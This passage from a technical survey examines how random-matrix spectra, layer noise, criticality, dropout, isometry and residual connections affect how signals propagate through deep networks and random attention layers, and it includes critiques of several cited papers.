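For activation functions with both a linear and a quadratic part, Benigni and Péché prove that the largest eigenvalue has the same limit as in a linear model with a rank-two perturbation. They calculate its position only for a closely related model, which they expect to give the same result. They do not determine the eigenvectors, but if the explanation by lengths is right, the eigenvector of the output covariance matrix should show which outputs have long weight vectors. Their proof requires a very smooth activation function, which excludes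 the ReLU, but *Deformed semicircle law and concentration of nonlinear random matrices* (2021) reports simulations with an isolated eigenvalue for a ReLU layer of width 100,000 with 1,000 inputs.

An isolated eigenvalue is therefore weak evidence of structure in the data unless $a_2$ is zero. If the largest eigenvalue is an uninformative spike, its eigenvector is unrelated to the labels, so measuring alignment with that eigenvector alone can miss a signal that may be intact in the second. Using weights and inputs of ±1 is one way to prevent uninformative spikes, since $\kappa$ is then zero.

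The quadratic part of an activation function can also expose a signal. *Eigen-Spike Emergence and Quadratic Equivalents for Conjugate Kernels on Nonlinearly Separable Data* (2026) deals with classes that no flat boundary can separate. Its analysis includes a term of rank one and size $\tau$ in the matrix of average products, and this term produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk only if

$$\tau>b^2\sqrt{c_0}\,(1+\sqrt{c_0}),$$

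which is $2b^2$ for $N=d$. The linear part of the activation function is a handicap here, because it spreads out the bulk that the new eigenvalue has to clear. For differences between class means the opposite is true, and a larger linear share makes the spike easier to see.

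## Noise through many random layers

A weak signal becomes less prominent with every random layer, until the bulk absorbs its spike. That calculation left out noise added by the layers themselves. In an analogue chip, each layer adds noise, which later layers process together with the signal.

### Noise added at every layer

Take $L$ square linear layers with orthogonal weights and add independent Gaussian noise of variance $\tau^2$ after each one. Orthogonal matrices preserve lengths, so the signal keeps variance 1 in every direction, and the noise from every layer reaches the output at full strength. The total noise variance is $L\tau^2$, so

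$$\frac Id=\frac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{1}{L\tau^2}\right).$$

With $\tau^2=0.01$, 2.31 nats per dimension remain after one layer, $\tfrac12\ln 11=1.20$ after ten, and 0.35 after a hundred. While the total noise is small, each doubling of the depth removes about $\tfrac12\ln2=0.35$ nats per dimension.

The scale of the weights matters much more. If each layer multiplies every direction by a gain $g$ before adding its noise, the signal-to-noise ratio at the output is

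$$\frac{g^2-1}{\tau^2\,(1-g^{-2L})}.$$

With $g^2=0.9$, only about 0.0001 nats of information about the input remain after a hundred layers, because the signal shrinks while each layer adds fresh noise. With $g^2=1.1$, the information stays above 1.20 nats at any depth, because the signal is amplified before later layers add their noise. However, a hundred layers also multiply the signal's variance by about 14,000. That growth could exceed a physical device's range, and an activation function such as tanh would clip the signal.

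For Gaussian weights of variance $1/d$, the formula for inputs with unequal variances works one layer at a time, because each layer's weights are independent of everything before them. With $\tau^2=0.01$ it gives these values:

| Weights | Information, 1 layer | Information, 10 layers | Error, 1 layer | Error, 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 2.31 | 1.20 | 0.010 | 0.091 |
| Gaussian | 1.90 | 0.34 | 0.095 | 0.71 |

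A single Gaussian layer loses 18% of the information that an orthogonal one keeps, but ten lose 72%.

### Products of Gaussian matrices

The gap widens because the gains of successive layers multiply. Ignoring the noise, $L$ linear layers multiply the input by one matrix, the product of all the weight matrices. Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017), in *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, describe its spectrum for square Gaussian matrices. The squared gains still average 1, but their variance is $L$, and the largest one is

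$$\lambda_{\max}=\frac{(L+1)^{L+1}}{L^L}\approx eL .$$

This is 4 for one layer, 28.5 for ten and 273 for a hundred.

Most of the other gains shrink with depth. The determinant of a product is the product of the determinants, so the average of $\ln\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a squared gain, adds across layers. It is −1 for one square Gaussian layer and $-L$ for $L$ layers. After ten layers the geometric mean of the squared gains is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, although their ordinary mean is still 1. A common way to count the directions that carry most of the output variance is $(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2 / \sum_i \lambda_i^2$, which gives $d/(L+1)$. Of 1,000 directions, about 91 therefore carry most of the variance after ten layers, and about ten do after a hundred. Layer noise then hides most of the rest.

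These formulas assume that the layer width $d$ is much larger than the network depth $L$. If the width stays fixed while the depth increases, the ratio between the two largest gains grows roughly like $e^{L/(2d)}$, and eventually a single direction dominates the output.

### A clean input and its noisy copy

With activation functions the network is no longer a matrix product, so theorists instead follow two inputs through it, for example an image and a noisy copy of the image. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, worked out how the relation between the two changes from layer to layer. Their weights are Gaussian with variance $\sigma_w^2/d$, and each weighted sum also gets a random constant, the bias, with variance $\sigma_b^2$. In a wide layer the sums are close to Gaussian, and their variance $q$ follows the length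 map

$$q_\ell=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\varphi(\sqrt{q_{\ell-1}}\,z)^2\right]+\sigma_b^2,$$

where $z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. For tanh, $q$ usually settles at a fixed value $q^*$ within about four layers. After that, the correlation $c$ between the sums for the two inputs follows the correlation map

$$c_\ell=\frac{1}{q^*}\left(\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E[\varphi(u_1)\varphi(u_2)]+\sigma_b^2\right),$$

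where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are Gaussian with variance $q^*$ and correlation $c_{\ell-1}$.

Identical inputs stay identical, so $c=1$ is a fixed point. What happens to a slightly noisy copy depends on the slope of the map there,

$$\chi=\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\varphi'(\sqrt{q^*}\,z)^2\right].$$

A noisy copy with a small noise variance $\sigma^2$ starts at $c\approx1-\sigma^2/2$, and each layer multiplies the gap $1-c$ by about $\chi$. With $\chi=0.9$, fifty layers shrink the gap to 0.5% of its original size. With $\chi=1.1$, fifty layers would multiply the gap by 117 if it stayed small enough for the approximation to hold.

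When $\chi<1$ the network is in the ordered phase, where both input noise and real differences between images shrink with depth until every input produces the same output. When $\chi>1$ it is in the chaotic phase, where the correlation between an image and its noisy copy falls to a lower fixed point $c^*$. The correlation between two unrelated images converges to the same $c^*$, so deep in the network a noisy copy is no closer to the original than a different picture is. The critical line $\chi=1$ separates the phases in the plane of $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_b$, and for tanh it starts at $\sigma_w=1$ when there are no biases. Poole and colleagues found that the maps closely matched simulated networks with 1,000 units per layer. The correlations took about 20 layers to approach $c^*$.

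Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, used this to predict how deep a network can be and still train. Away from the critical line, the distance of $c$ from $c^*$ decays like $e^{-\ell/\xi}$, and in the ordered phase the depth scale is $\xi=-1/\ln\chi$. At the critical line $\xi$ is infinite. They hypothesised that a network can learn only if its depth is not much larger than $\xi$, since otherwise the training examples become indistinguishable by the last layers. They trained tanh networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with different weight variances, optimisers and training times. Networks trained successfully up to a depth of about $6\xi$, which for $\chi=0.9$ is 57 layers. The factor 6 came from the experiments, and Schoenholz and colleagues had no explanation for it.

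A network that can be trained does not necessarily perform well on new data. *Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) cites studies in which starting on the critical line did not by itself lead to good generalisation.

### Dropout removes the critical point

Dropout is a training method that sets each output to zero at random, keeping it with probability $p$ and scaling the survivors up by $1/p$. It is therefore a form of layer noise. Send the same input through the network twice with different random choices, and the two copies no longer match. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated that identical copies leave the next layer with correlation

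$$1-\frac{1-p}{p\,q^*}\,\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb E\!\left[\varphi(\sqrt{q^*}z)^2\right],$$

which without biases is exactly $p$. So $c=1$ is not a fixed point for any $p<1$, there is no sharp transition, and $\xi$ is finite everywhere. On MNIST, dropping just 1% of the outputs limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers. Dropout near the old critical line leaves the size of the gradients stable but decorrelates the gradients of different examples. The measured limits followed $\xi$ rather than the scale for gradient size, which indicates that the correlations were what mattered. *Dropout Universality* (2026) finds that $\xi$ follows different scaling laws for smooth and kinked activation functions, and the theory there favours concentrating dropout near the input.

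ReLU networks need separate treatment because nothing limits the size of their outputs. Pretorius, Van Biljon and colleagues (2018), in *Critical initialisation for deep signal propagation in noisy rectifier neural networks*, multiplied each output by random noise with mean 1 and mean square $\mu_2$, which for dropout is $1/p$. Half of a ReLU's inputs are negative, so without biases the length map is $q_\ell=\tfrac12\sigma_w^2\mu_2\,q_{\ell-1}$. The variance stays constant only if

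$$\sigma_w^2=\frac{2}{\mu_2},$$

or $\sigma_w^2=2p$ for dropout. The usual ReLU setting, $\sigma_w^2=2$, ignores the noise. With $p=0.6$ the variance then grows by a factor of 1.67 per layer and exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number after about 174 layers. Pretorius and colleagues sent MNIST and CIFAR-10 images through such networks, and the variance overflowed at close to the predicted depths. With the corrected weights it stayed stable.

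They conclude that no critical initialisation exists for additive noise of variance $\tau^2$. At $\sigma_w^2=2$ the variance grows by $2\tau^2$ per layer, accumulating steadily as in the orthogonal linear network. A smaller $\sigma_w^2$ stops the growth but also shrinks the signal by a constant factor per layer, so in a deep network the stable variance is almost entirely noise.

Keeping the variance constant doesn't keep inputs distinguishable. With the corrected weights, the correlation map for a noisy ReLU network is

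$$c_\ell=\frac{1}{\mu_2}\left[\frac{c\arcsin c+\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\pi}+\frac c2\right],\qquad c=c_{\ell-1}.$$

Solving for the fixed point and the slope there gives the following values for dropout.

| Keep probability $p$ | Corrected $\sigma_w$ | Final correlation $c^*$ | Depth scale $\xi$ | $6\xi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.34 | 0.63 | 2.3 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 5 |

Without noise, every pair of inputs becomes perfectly correlated, but the correlation converges as a power law instead of exponentially, so information about their differences persists through many more layers. Pretorius and colleagues trained networks of various depths on both datasets with dropout and the corrected weights. The loss on held-out data again became poor beyond a depth of roughly $6\xi$, though this limit matched the training loss less well.

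The correction makes the weights smaller, which also shrinks the gradients. If all layers have the same width, the variance of the gradients falls by a factor of $\mu_2$ per layer, or about 1,000 over ten layers at $p=0.5$. Pretorius and colleagues calculate that the gradients would stay stable if each layer were $\mu_2$ times as wide as the one before, but the layers would soon become impractically wide.

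### Dynamical isometry

The input-output Jacobian $J$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, determines how a network changes weak noise in each direction. A small disturbance $n$ at the input becomes $Jn$ at the output, so weak input noise of variance $\sigma^2$ produces output noise with covariance $\sigma^2JJ^{\mathsf T}$. The average squared singular value of $J$ is $\chi^L$, so the condition $\chi=1$ sets this average to 1, but individual singular values can still be far from 1. Dynamical isometry is the stronger condition that all the singular values are close to 1. The network then approximately preserves the size of any small difference between inputs, and of the error signals that training sends backwards.

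Pennington and colleagues calculated the spectrum of $J$ with free probability. Each layer contributes its weight matrix and a diagonal matrix of the activation function's slopes. The calculation treats all of these as independent, and if each is scaled so that its squared singular values average 1, the variances of the squared singular values add up in the product. A square Gaussian matrix contributes 1 and an orthogonal matrix contributes 0. If the slope is 1 for a share $\omega$ of the units and 0 for the rest, the slopes contribute $(1-\omega)/\omega$. On the critical line, the variance of the squared singular values of $J$ is therefore:

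| Activation function | Gaussian weights | Orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|
| none | $L$ | 0 |
| ReLU ($\omega=\tfrac12$) | $2L$ | $L$ |
| hardtanh | $L/\omega$ | $L(1-\omega)/\omega$ |

Gaussian weights can't give isometry in a deep network, because the variance of the Jacobian's squared singular values is at least $L$ with any activation function. Orthogonal weights don't give isometry in ReLU networks either, because half of the units have slope zero at any weight scale. A deep orthogonal ReLU network is about as badly conditioned as a Gaussian linear one. With hardtanh, $\omega$ depends on how many sums fall between −1 and 1, and it approaches 1 as $\sigma_w$ moves down the critical line towards 1. To keep the variance at 1 over 100 layers, $\omega$ must be 0.99, which requires sums with a variance of about 0.15. Isometry therefore comes from keeping units almost always on the linear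 part of the activation function, which makes each layer nearly linear.

The predicted spectra matched simulated networks of width 1,000. Pennington and colleagues then trained networks with 200 layers of width 400 on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers, using tanh or ReLU and Gaussian or orthogonal weights. Learning speed depended strongly on how close the networks were to isometry at initialisation, and every optimiser ranked them in the same order. Networks with isometry learned orders of magnitude faster than those without. But isometry doesn't stop layer noise from accumulating. The orthogonal linear network at the start of this section has perfect isometry and still loses information at every layer.

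### Information at initialisation

The critical line, which describes pairs of inputs, also marks where the information bounds peak. Tanner and Ughi applied their Gaussian lower bound to deep tanh networks of width 90 with layer noise of standard deviation 0.1. They estimated the bound from sampled inputs at points along the critical line. It fell with every layer and was largest near $\sigma_w=1$, $\sigma_b=0$. When they set the biases to zero and varied $\sigma_w$ instead, the peak moved to $\sigma_w=1$ as the depth grew. The bound is lower for smaller weights because the noise overwhelms the signal, and for larger weights because tanh saturates.

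They also derived a quick approximation, $\tfrac d2\ln(q/q_c)$, where $q$ is the variance of a weighted sum and $q_c$ is the part of it that the input doesn't explain linearly. It replaces the covariance matrices with their averages over the weights, which ignores the spread of the singular values. For the first layer, with $\sigma_w=1$ and no biases, it gives 2.31 nats per dimension, the value for an orthogonal layer, although a wide Gaussian layer transmits only 1.90. The approximation is therefore not a lower bound, unlike the sampled version, but it remains useful for locating the peak, where the two versions agreed well.

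### Residual connections

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes $x+f(x)$. For a linear layer this is the matrix $I+\varepsilon A$, where $A$ is Gaussian with entries of variance $1/d$. Its squared gains average $1+\varepsilon^2$, and their variance is $1-(1+\varepsilon^2)^{-2}$ after rescaling the average to 1. As before, the variances of successive layers add up. With $\varepsilon^2=1$ the total over $L$ layers is $0.75L$, compared with $L$ for a plain Gaussian network. With $\varepsilon^2=1/L$ it stays near 2 at any depth, and the average squared gain before rescaling grows only to about $e$. Residual connections therefore keep a deep random network well conditioned if the random part of each layer starts small. They also limit rank collapse, where all the outputs of an attention network become alike.

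Yu and Tomasi (2019) proved in *Identity Connections in Residual Nets Improve Noise Stability* that a simplified residual network computes the same function as a plain network with 1 added to certain weights, so the two differ only in their starting weights. In their trained image classifiers, going from 20 to 44 layers raised the plain network's error on CIFAR-10 from 12.6% to 22.1%, but the residual network's only from 11.3% to 11.8%.

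Yu and Tomasi measured noise stability with the interlayer cushion, a block's gain for the actual input divided by its typical gain for random noise. In the fifth of nine blocks of a 20-layer network, it averaged 0.20 with a residual connection and $2.7\times10^{-7}$ without. The size of this gap probably has little to do with noise, because the plain block contains batch normalisation, which rescales values to a fixed variance. If it computes the scale from the current inputs, multiplying them by a constant doesn't change the output, and the cushion is zero up to rounding error. Their simplified networks are better evidence because they have no batch normalisation. The residual versions were less sensitive to noise in the weights in all but two layers, although Yu and Tomasi left out the 1s added by the residual connections when measuring the size of those weights, which favours the residual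 networks.

### Noise in trained networks

Semenova, Larger and Brunner (2021), in *Understanding and mitigating noise in trained deep neural networks*, studied how noise accumulates in analogue hardware. They began with 12-layer networks whose weights were all equal, where each layer multiplies the noise variance by the square of the activation function's slope. When the slope never exceeded 1, the noise stayed at the level of a single unit. With a steeper function, the noise grew at first and then levelled off because the function saturates. They conclude that noise accumulation is bounded and that gentle slopes suppress it entirely. But a slope below 1 also shrinks the differences between inputs, as in the ordered phase. Their signal-to-noise ratio divides an output's mean by its standard deviation over repeated runs, so it can be high even when every input produces nearly the same output.

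They then trained three networks without noise, to recognise digits, to recognise clothing and to predict a chaotic time series, and added noise afterwards. For trained weights, the factor by which a layer multiplies the noise variance is approximately

$$m\,\overline{W^2}\;\overline{\varphi'^2},$$

where $m$ is the width of the previous layer and the bars denote averages over the weights and the units. This is $\chi$ with the measured mean square of the weights in place of $\sigma_w^2/m$. Predictions from such averages agreed well with the simulated noise at the output of all three networks, so the mean-field recursion survived training here. Each network had only two hidden layers, though, and tells us little about accumulation over depth.

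Maksimov, Moskvitin and Semenova (2026), in *Internal noise in deep neural networks*, trained digit classifiers with up to three hidden layers and added noise to one layer at a time. Wider networks were more robust, as expected when independent noise averages out. Noise added before the activation function did less damage than the same noise added afterwards, because the sigmoid flattens large disturbances. In a network with one hidden layer of 20 units, accuracy stayed at about 94% when additive noise after the activation function had a standard deviation of up to 0.14, but fell to 32% at 1.4.

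Noise added after the activation function also reduced accuracy more in earlier layers. Maksimov and colleagues attribute this to the factor $m\overline{W^2}$, which was above 1 in every network they trained. In the network with three hidden layers of 20 units, it was 13 and 17 for the weights between hidden layers. But the noise also passes through the sigmoid, whose slope is at most ¼, so its variance falls by a factor of at least 16 each time. The net factors are then at most 0.83 and 1.06, and in a network with 350, 250 and 200 units they are at most 0.56 and 0.32. The mean-field formula therefore predicts that noise from the first hidden layer of the wider network reaches the output weaker than noise from the last, but the early noise reduced accuracy more. A likely reason is that training aligns the layers so that early noise ends up in directions that later weights amplify, an effect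 that the average of the squared weights doesn't capture.

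## Attention layers with random weights

The layers discussed so far multiply every input by the same matrix. An attention layer, the core of the transformer networks behind today's language models, mixes a sequence of vectors using weights that it computes from the vectors themselves. Noise in the input therefore affects both the vectors and the weights used to mix them.

### The mixing matrix

A transformer splits a text into $T$ tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one by a vector of $d$ numbers. Put the tokens in the rows of a $T\times d$ matrix $X$. The layer multiplies each token by a weight matrix $W_Q$ to get its query and by another, $W_K$, to get its key. Both have $p$ entries. The score $S_{ij}$ is the inner product of query $i$ and key $j$, divided by $\sqrt p$. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

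$$A_{ij}=\frac{e^{\beta S_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{\beta S_{ik}}}.$$

The weights are positive and each row of $A$ adds up to 1, so row $i$ of $AX$ is a weighted average of the tokens. Multiplying these averages by a third matrix, $W_V$, gives the output $AXW_V$. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores, and at $\beta=0$ every weight is $1/T$. Real transformers run several such heads side by side and alternate them with ordinary layers.

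### One large singular value and a shrinking bulk

Let the tokens have length 1 and be perpendicular to one another, which requires $T\le d$, and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ have independent Gaussian entries with variance 1. Each score is then close to a standard Gaussian, and $e^{\beta S_{ij}}$ has mean $e^{\beta^2/2}$. In a long sequence, the sum in every row is close to $T$ times this mean, so

$$A_{ij}\approx\frac{1+F_{ij}}{T},\qquad F_{ij}=e^{\beta S_{ij}-\beta^2/2}-1,$$

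where $F_{ij}$ has mean zero and variance $e^{\beta^2}-1$. The constant part, with every entry equal to $1/T$, replaces each token by the plain average of all tokens. Its only nonzero singular value is 1. The singular values of $F/T$ are of order $1/\sqrt T$, so they shrink as the sequence gets longer. With 1,000 tokens, $\beta=1$ and $p=T$, the largest of them is about 0.095.

Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, described this gap between one singular value near 1 and a shrinking bulk. Their proof treated the entries $e^{\beta S_{ij}}$ as independent, which would give the bulk a Marchenko–Pastur law. The entries are in fact dependent, because all scores in a row share a query and all scores in a column share a key. Hayase, Collins and Karakida (2026), in *Gaussian Equivalence for Self-Attention*, proved what the bulk really looks like when $T$, $d$ and $p$ grow in proportion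 and $\beta$ stays fixed. Subtract $1/T$ from every weight and multiply by $\sqrt T$. The squared singular values then have the same limiting distribution as those of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\left(\beta S+\sqrt{e^{\beta^2}-1-\beta^2}\;Z\right),$$

where $Z$ has independent standard Gaussian entries. This is Gaussian equivalence for the exponential function, whose linear share is $b^2=\beta^2/(e^{\beta^2}-1)$, or 0.58 at $\beta=1$. The earlier theorems didn't cover attention because softmax doesn't act on each entry separately, since it also divides by a sum over the row. Hayase and colleagues showed that these sums fluctuate too little to affect the limit.

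The shared queries and keys widen the bulk. The squared singular values, divided by their mean, have variance $1+b^4T/p$, compared with 1 under the Marchenko–Pastur law. For $\beta=1$ and $p=T$, the variance is 1.34. The linear term is larger than the independent noise when $\beta$ is below about 1.12, and smaller above that. In simulations with 1,000 tokens and $\beta=1$, the bulk of real softmax matrices was almost indistinguishable from that of the linear model.

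A law for the bulk doesn't exclude a few isolated singular values, and the simulated softmax matrices did have second and third singular values somewhat above those of the linear model. Hayase and colleagues suspected a spike caused by the nonlinearity. Jerschow (2026), in *Bulk-edge sticking beyond the Perron mode in Gaussian softmax attention*, proved that none survives in the limit. For every fixed $k\ge2$, $T s_k^2$ converges to the upper edge of the bulk. For $p=T$, the edge is

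$$\frac{\beta^2\bigl(1+(r+2)t+t^2\bigr)^2}{t(1+t)},\qquad r=\frac{e^{\beta^2}-1-\beta^2}{\beta^2},$$

where $t$ is the root between 0 and 1 of $2t^3+3t^2+rt-1=0$. At $\beta=1$ this gives 9.01, while the independence assumption gives 6.87.

Softmax avoids the uninformative spikes that vectors of unequal length cause in ordinary layers, even though the exponential has a quadratic part that could produce them. A long query raises a whole row of exponentials, but dividing by the row sum cancels this. A long key raises the same column in every row, which only tilts the averaging direction slightly. A clearly separate second singular value in a long sequence therefore points to structure in the tokens or the weights.

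### Rank collapse

Each token is the average token plus a difference. Because the rows of $A$ add up to 1, multiplying by $A$ leaves the average unchanged. The differences reach the output only through $F/T$, whose singular values are of order $1/\sqrt T$. $W_V$ acts on both parts in the same way, so every layer makes the tokens more similar to one another, an effect called rank collapse.

For $T=1{,}000$ perpendicular tokens and $\beta=1$, the average of the tokens has squared length $1/T$ and each mixed token has squared length about $e^{\beta^2}/T$, so after one layer two tokens have a cosine similarity of about $e^{-\beta^2}=0.37$. If the network rescales the tokens to length 1, a second layer raises the similarity to about 0.999. Similar tokens have similar keys, so their scores are closer together and the next layer's weights are more nearly uniform. Each layer therefore shrinks the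 differences by a larger factor than the one before. *Two failure modes of deep transformers and how to avoid them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) cites a 2021 result that networks made only of attention layers collapse doubly exponentially with depth.

Nait Saada and colleagues measure collapse by the stable rank of the outputs' Gram matrix, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. They prove that it tends to 1 after a single layer as $T$ grows, and they call this rank collapse in width. Their conclusion still holds after the correction to the bulk, because all singular values except the largest still shrink to zero. But a stable rank of 1 doesn't mean that the tokens are the same. After the first layer in the example, 63% of the variance still lies in the differences between tokens. This variance is spread over about a thousand directions, each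 with a tiny eigenvalue, so squaring the eigenvalues makes its contribution to the stable rank negligible. Much less layer noise would be needed to hide these directions than to hide the average.

Their remedy is to subtract $1/T$ from every attention weight. They prove that the stable rank after one layer then grows in proportion to $T$. However, the layer also deletes anything that all the tokens share. Their proofs for deep networks replace attention with independent random matrices whose rows add up to 1. In their simulations of actual softmax networks, the stable rank still fell towards 1 with longer sequences when they added residual connections, layer normalisation (which rescales each token to a fixed length) or both, but subtracting $1/T$ prevented this.

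The subtraction slowed the collapse with depth but did not stop it. Even with $A$ replaced by the identity matrix, the stable rank fell from layer to layer, because the product of the Gaussian matrices $W_V$ is badly conditioned, as in any deep linear network. Untrained encoders from the BERT family of language models also collapsed in width and in depth when Nait Saada and colleagues fed them real sentences. The tokens in those sentences are far from perpendicular, so the gap doesn't depend on assuming perpendicular tokens.

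### What residual connections change

With a residual connection of strength $\alpha$, the output becomes $AXW_V+\alpha X$. Let $h$ be the cosine similarity between two tokens of length 1. When attention is nearly uniform, it produces almost the same vector for every token, with squared length about $h$, and a random $W_V$ turns this vector in a direction unrelated to the tokens. Adding $\alpha X$ and rescaling to length 1 gives a new similarity $h'$ with

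$$\frac1{h'}-1=\frac{\alpha^2}{1+\alpha^2}\left(\frac1h-1\right).$$

With $\alpha=1$, the quantity $1/h-1$ halves in every layer. Tokens that start with a similarity of 0.1 reach 0.998 after 12 layers, so an ordinary residual connection slows the collapse without preventing it. Keeping the similarity below 0.5 through 60 layers requires $\alpha$ above 5. This calculation omits the ordinary layers in between.

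Giorlandino and Goldt include those layers, and they also let the scores grow with the sequence, with a standard deviation of $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$. A row of attention weights then has the same form as a model of disordered materials that physicists solved in the 1980s. In the limit of long sequences there is a sharp threshold at

$$\beta_c=\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-h}}.$$

Below $\beta_c$, the attention weights are nearly uniform, and a layer without a residual connection maps every token to the same direction. Above it, a few tokens receive a finite share of the attention. The sum of the squared attention weights in a row tends to $1-\beta_c/\beta$, and the similarity after the layer is $h/\bigl(1-\sqrt{2(1-h)}/\beta\bigr)$. This is below 1, so the tokens stay distinct, but each one attends to a few arbitrary others. Giorlandino and Goldt call this entropy collapse.

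For 1,000 unrelated tokens, the threshold corresponds to a score standard deviation of $\sqrt{2\ln1000}=3.7$. The transition is gradual at this length because the row sums stop fluctuating like a Gaussian at half the threshold. Hayase and colleagues ran simulations with the standard deviation fixed at $\beta$, in which the second singular value began to rise at about $\beta=1$ and the first at about $\beta=2$. They suggest that Gaussian equivalence breaks down when $\beta$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln T}$, but have not proved it.

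Giorlandino and Goldt tested their predictions on a 60-layer BERT network. At initialisation, the measured similarity between tokens of real text followed the calculated curves closely. They then trained the network from two starting points in each of the three regimes. It learned only when it started with small query and key weights and strong residual connections.

### Recovering a weak signal from a sequence

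Averaging tokens removes the differences between them, but it helps when they share a signal, because their independent noise partly cancels. In *How Does Attention Help?*, Seddik (2026) asks which averaging weights make a weak signal easiest to find.

Seddik's data model has a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. Half the token vectors are $+\mu$ and half are $-\mu$, each with added Gaussian noise of variance 1 in every coordinate. Each of the $T$ positions in a sequence has a sign, and the signs have correlation matrix $R$. Position $t$ receives a random token of its sign, with vector $x_t$. The layer pools the sequence into one vector $\sum_t w_tx_t$, using weights that sum to 1 and are the same for every sequence. From $N$ such vectors, Seddik computes the covariance matrix and the alignment of its leading eigenvector with $\mu$.

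Pooling gives the signal a variance of $w^{\mathsf T}Rw\,\|\mu\|^2$ and the noise a variance of $\|w\|^2$. The weights affect alignment only through the ratio

$$G=\frac{w^{\mathsf T}Rw}{\|w\|^2}.$$

Let $d$, $V$ and $N$ grow in proportion, with $\nu=d/V$ and $\delta=d/N$, while $T$ and $\|\mu\|$ stay fixed. Seddik's formulas simplify if one sets $x=G\|\mu\|^2-\nu$. A spike stands outside the bulk if $x$ is positive and

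$$x^3>(\nu+\delta+\nu\delta)\,x+2\nu\delta .$$

It then lies at $\|w\|^2(1+x)(1+\nu/x)(1+\delta/x)$, and the signal alignment is

$$\frac{x^3-(\nu+\delta+\nu\delta)\,x-2\nu\delta}{x^2(x+\delta)}.$$

With an unlimited vocabulary ($\nu=0$), the condition is $x>\sqrt\delta$, the phase transition for ordinary data. With unlimited sequences ($\delta=0$), it is $x>\sqrt\nu$. A threshold remains however much text there is because the noise in a token's vector is the same every time the token appears, so more sequences don't average it out.

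The largest possible $G$ is the largest eigenvalue of $R$, and the corresponding eigenvector gives the best weights. Seddik's main example is a prefix model, in which the first $L$ positions share one sign and the signs of the others are independent coin flips. The best weights are equal on the first $L$ positions and zero elsewhere, which gives $G=L$. Averaging uniformly over all $T$ positions gives $G=(L^2+T-L)/T$.

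The attention layer he compares with these is causal, so each token attends only to earlier ones. It has no trained weights, and its scores are inner products of the tokens divided by $d$. These scores vanish as $d$ grows, so each token averages equally over its predecessors. Averaging the outputs over all positions then gives early tokens more weight. For $T=10$, the pooling weights start at 0.38, 0.18 and 0.13 and fall to zero at the last position. The table shows the results for $L=3$, $\nu=0.625$ and $\delta=0.5$.

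| Pooling weights | $G$ | Smallest detectable $\lVert\mu\rVert$ | Alignment at $\lVert\mu\rVert=1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.60 | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Causal attention | 2.33 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Best | 3.00 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Seddik's claim that causal attention beats uniform averaging whenever $L<T$ is inconsistent with his own formulas. For $L=1$ all positions are independent, so $G=1$ whatever the weights. For $T=10$, causal attention is better for $L$ from 2 to 5 and worse from 6 on, and at $L=10$ its $G$ is 4.6, compared with 10 for uniform averaging. Its advantage comes from a fixed preference for early positions, which helps when the signal is in those positions.

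In simulations with $d=500$, $V=800$ and $N=1{,}000$, the histograms of eigenvalues followed the predicted bulk, which is wider than a Marchenko–Pastur law because of the finite vocabulary. The measured alignments also followed the predicted curves. However, Seddik reports the spike for causal attention at 3.17 when $\|\mu\|=2.5$, while his formulas give 3.53. In another simulation, the signal appeared in five of 20 positions with a pattern of signs, and the best weights did far better than uniform or causal ones, which were about equally poor. If the pattern mixes signs, some of the best weights are negative, which softmax cannot produce.

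Seddik also trained linear classifiers on the pooled vectors to predict the majority sign of the first three positions. The ranking matched the table at every signal strength, although his theorems don't cover classification accuracy. He also leaves open the case where the weights depend on the content of the sequence, which is the defining feature of attention.

### When each token attends to a single other token

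Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, let the attention weights depend on the noisy input. Their tokens have independent Gaussian entries of variance 1, and the noisy copy of $X$ is $Y=cX+\sqrt{1-c^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is fresh noise and $c$ is the correlation between $X$ and $Y$. Noise stability is the average product of an output for $X$ and the same output for $Y$. For a linear layer it is $c\|w\|^2$, where $w$ is the column of $W_V$ that produces this output. For attention it depends on $W=W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}$, because the score of tokens $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\mathsf T}Wx_j$. They keep $T$ fixed, let $d$ grow and omit the usual scaling of the scores.

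If $W$ is the identity, a token's score with itself is about $d$, while its scores with other tokens are of order $\sqrt d$. After softmax, each token's attention weight on itself therefore converges to 1. Haris and colleagues prove that the layer becomes linear and its stability tends to $c\|w\|^2$.

They argue, without a full proof, that the same holds if $W=UU^{\mathsf T}$, where $U$ is a random matrix with $k$ columns and $k$ is much smaller than $d$. Projecting the tokens onto $k$ random directions roughly preserves their inner products, so a token's score with itself is still the largest, provided $k$ is well above $\ln T$. Training may also produce low-rank weights. According to *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025), weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, favours them in a single attention head, though these weights are fitted to data rather than random.

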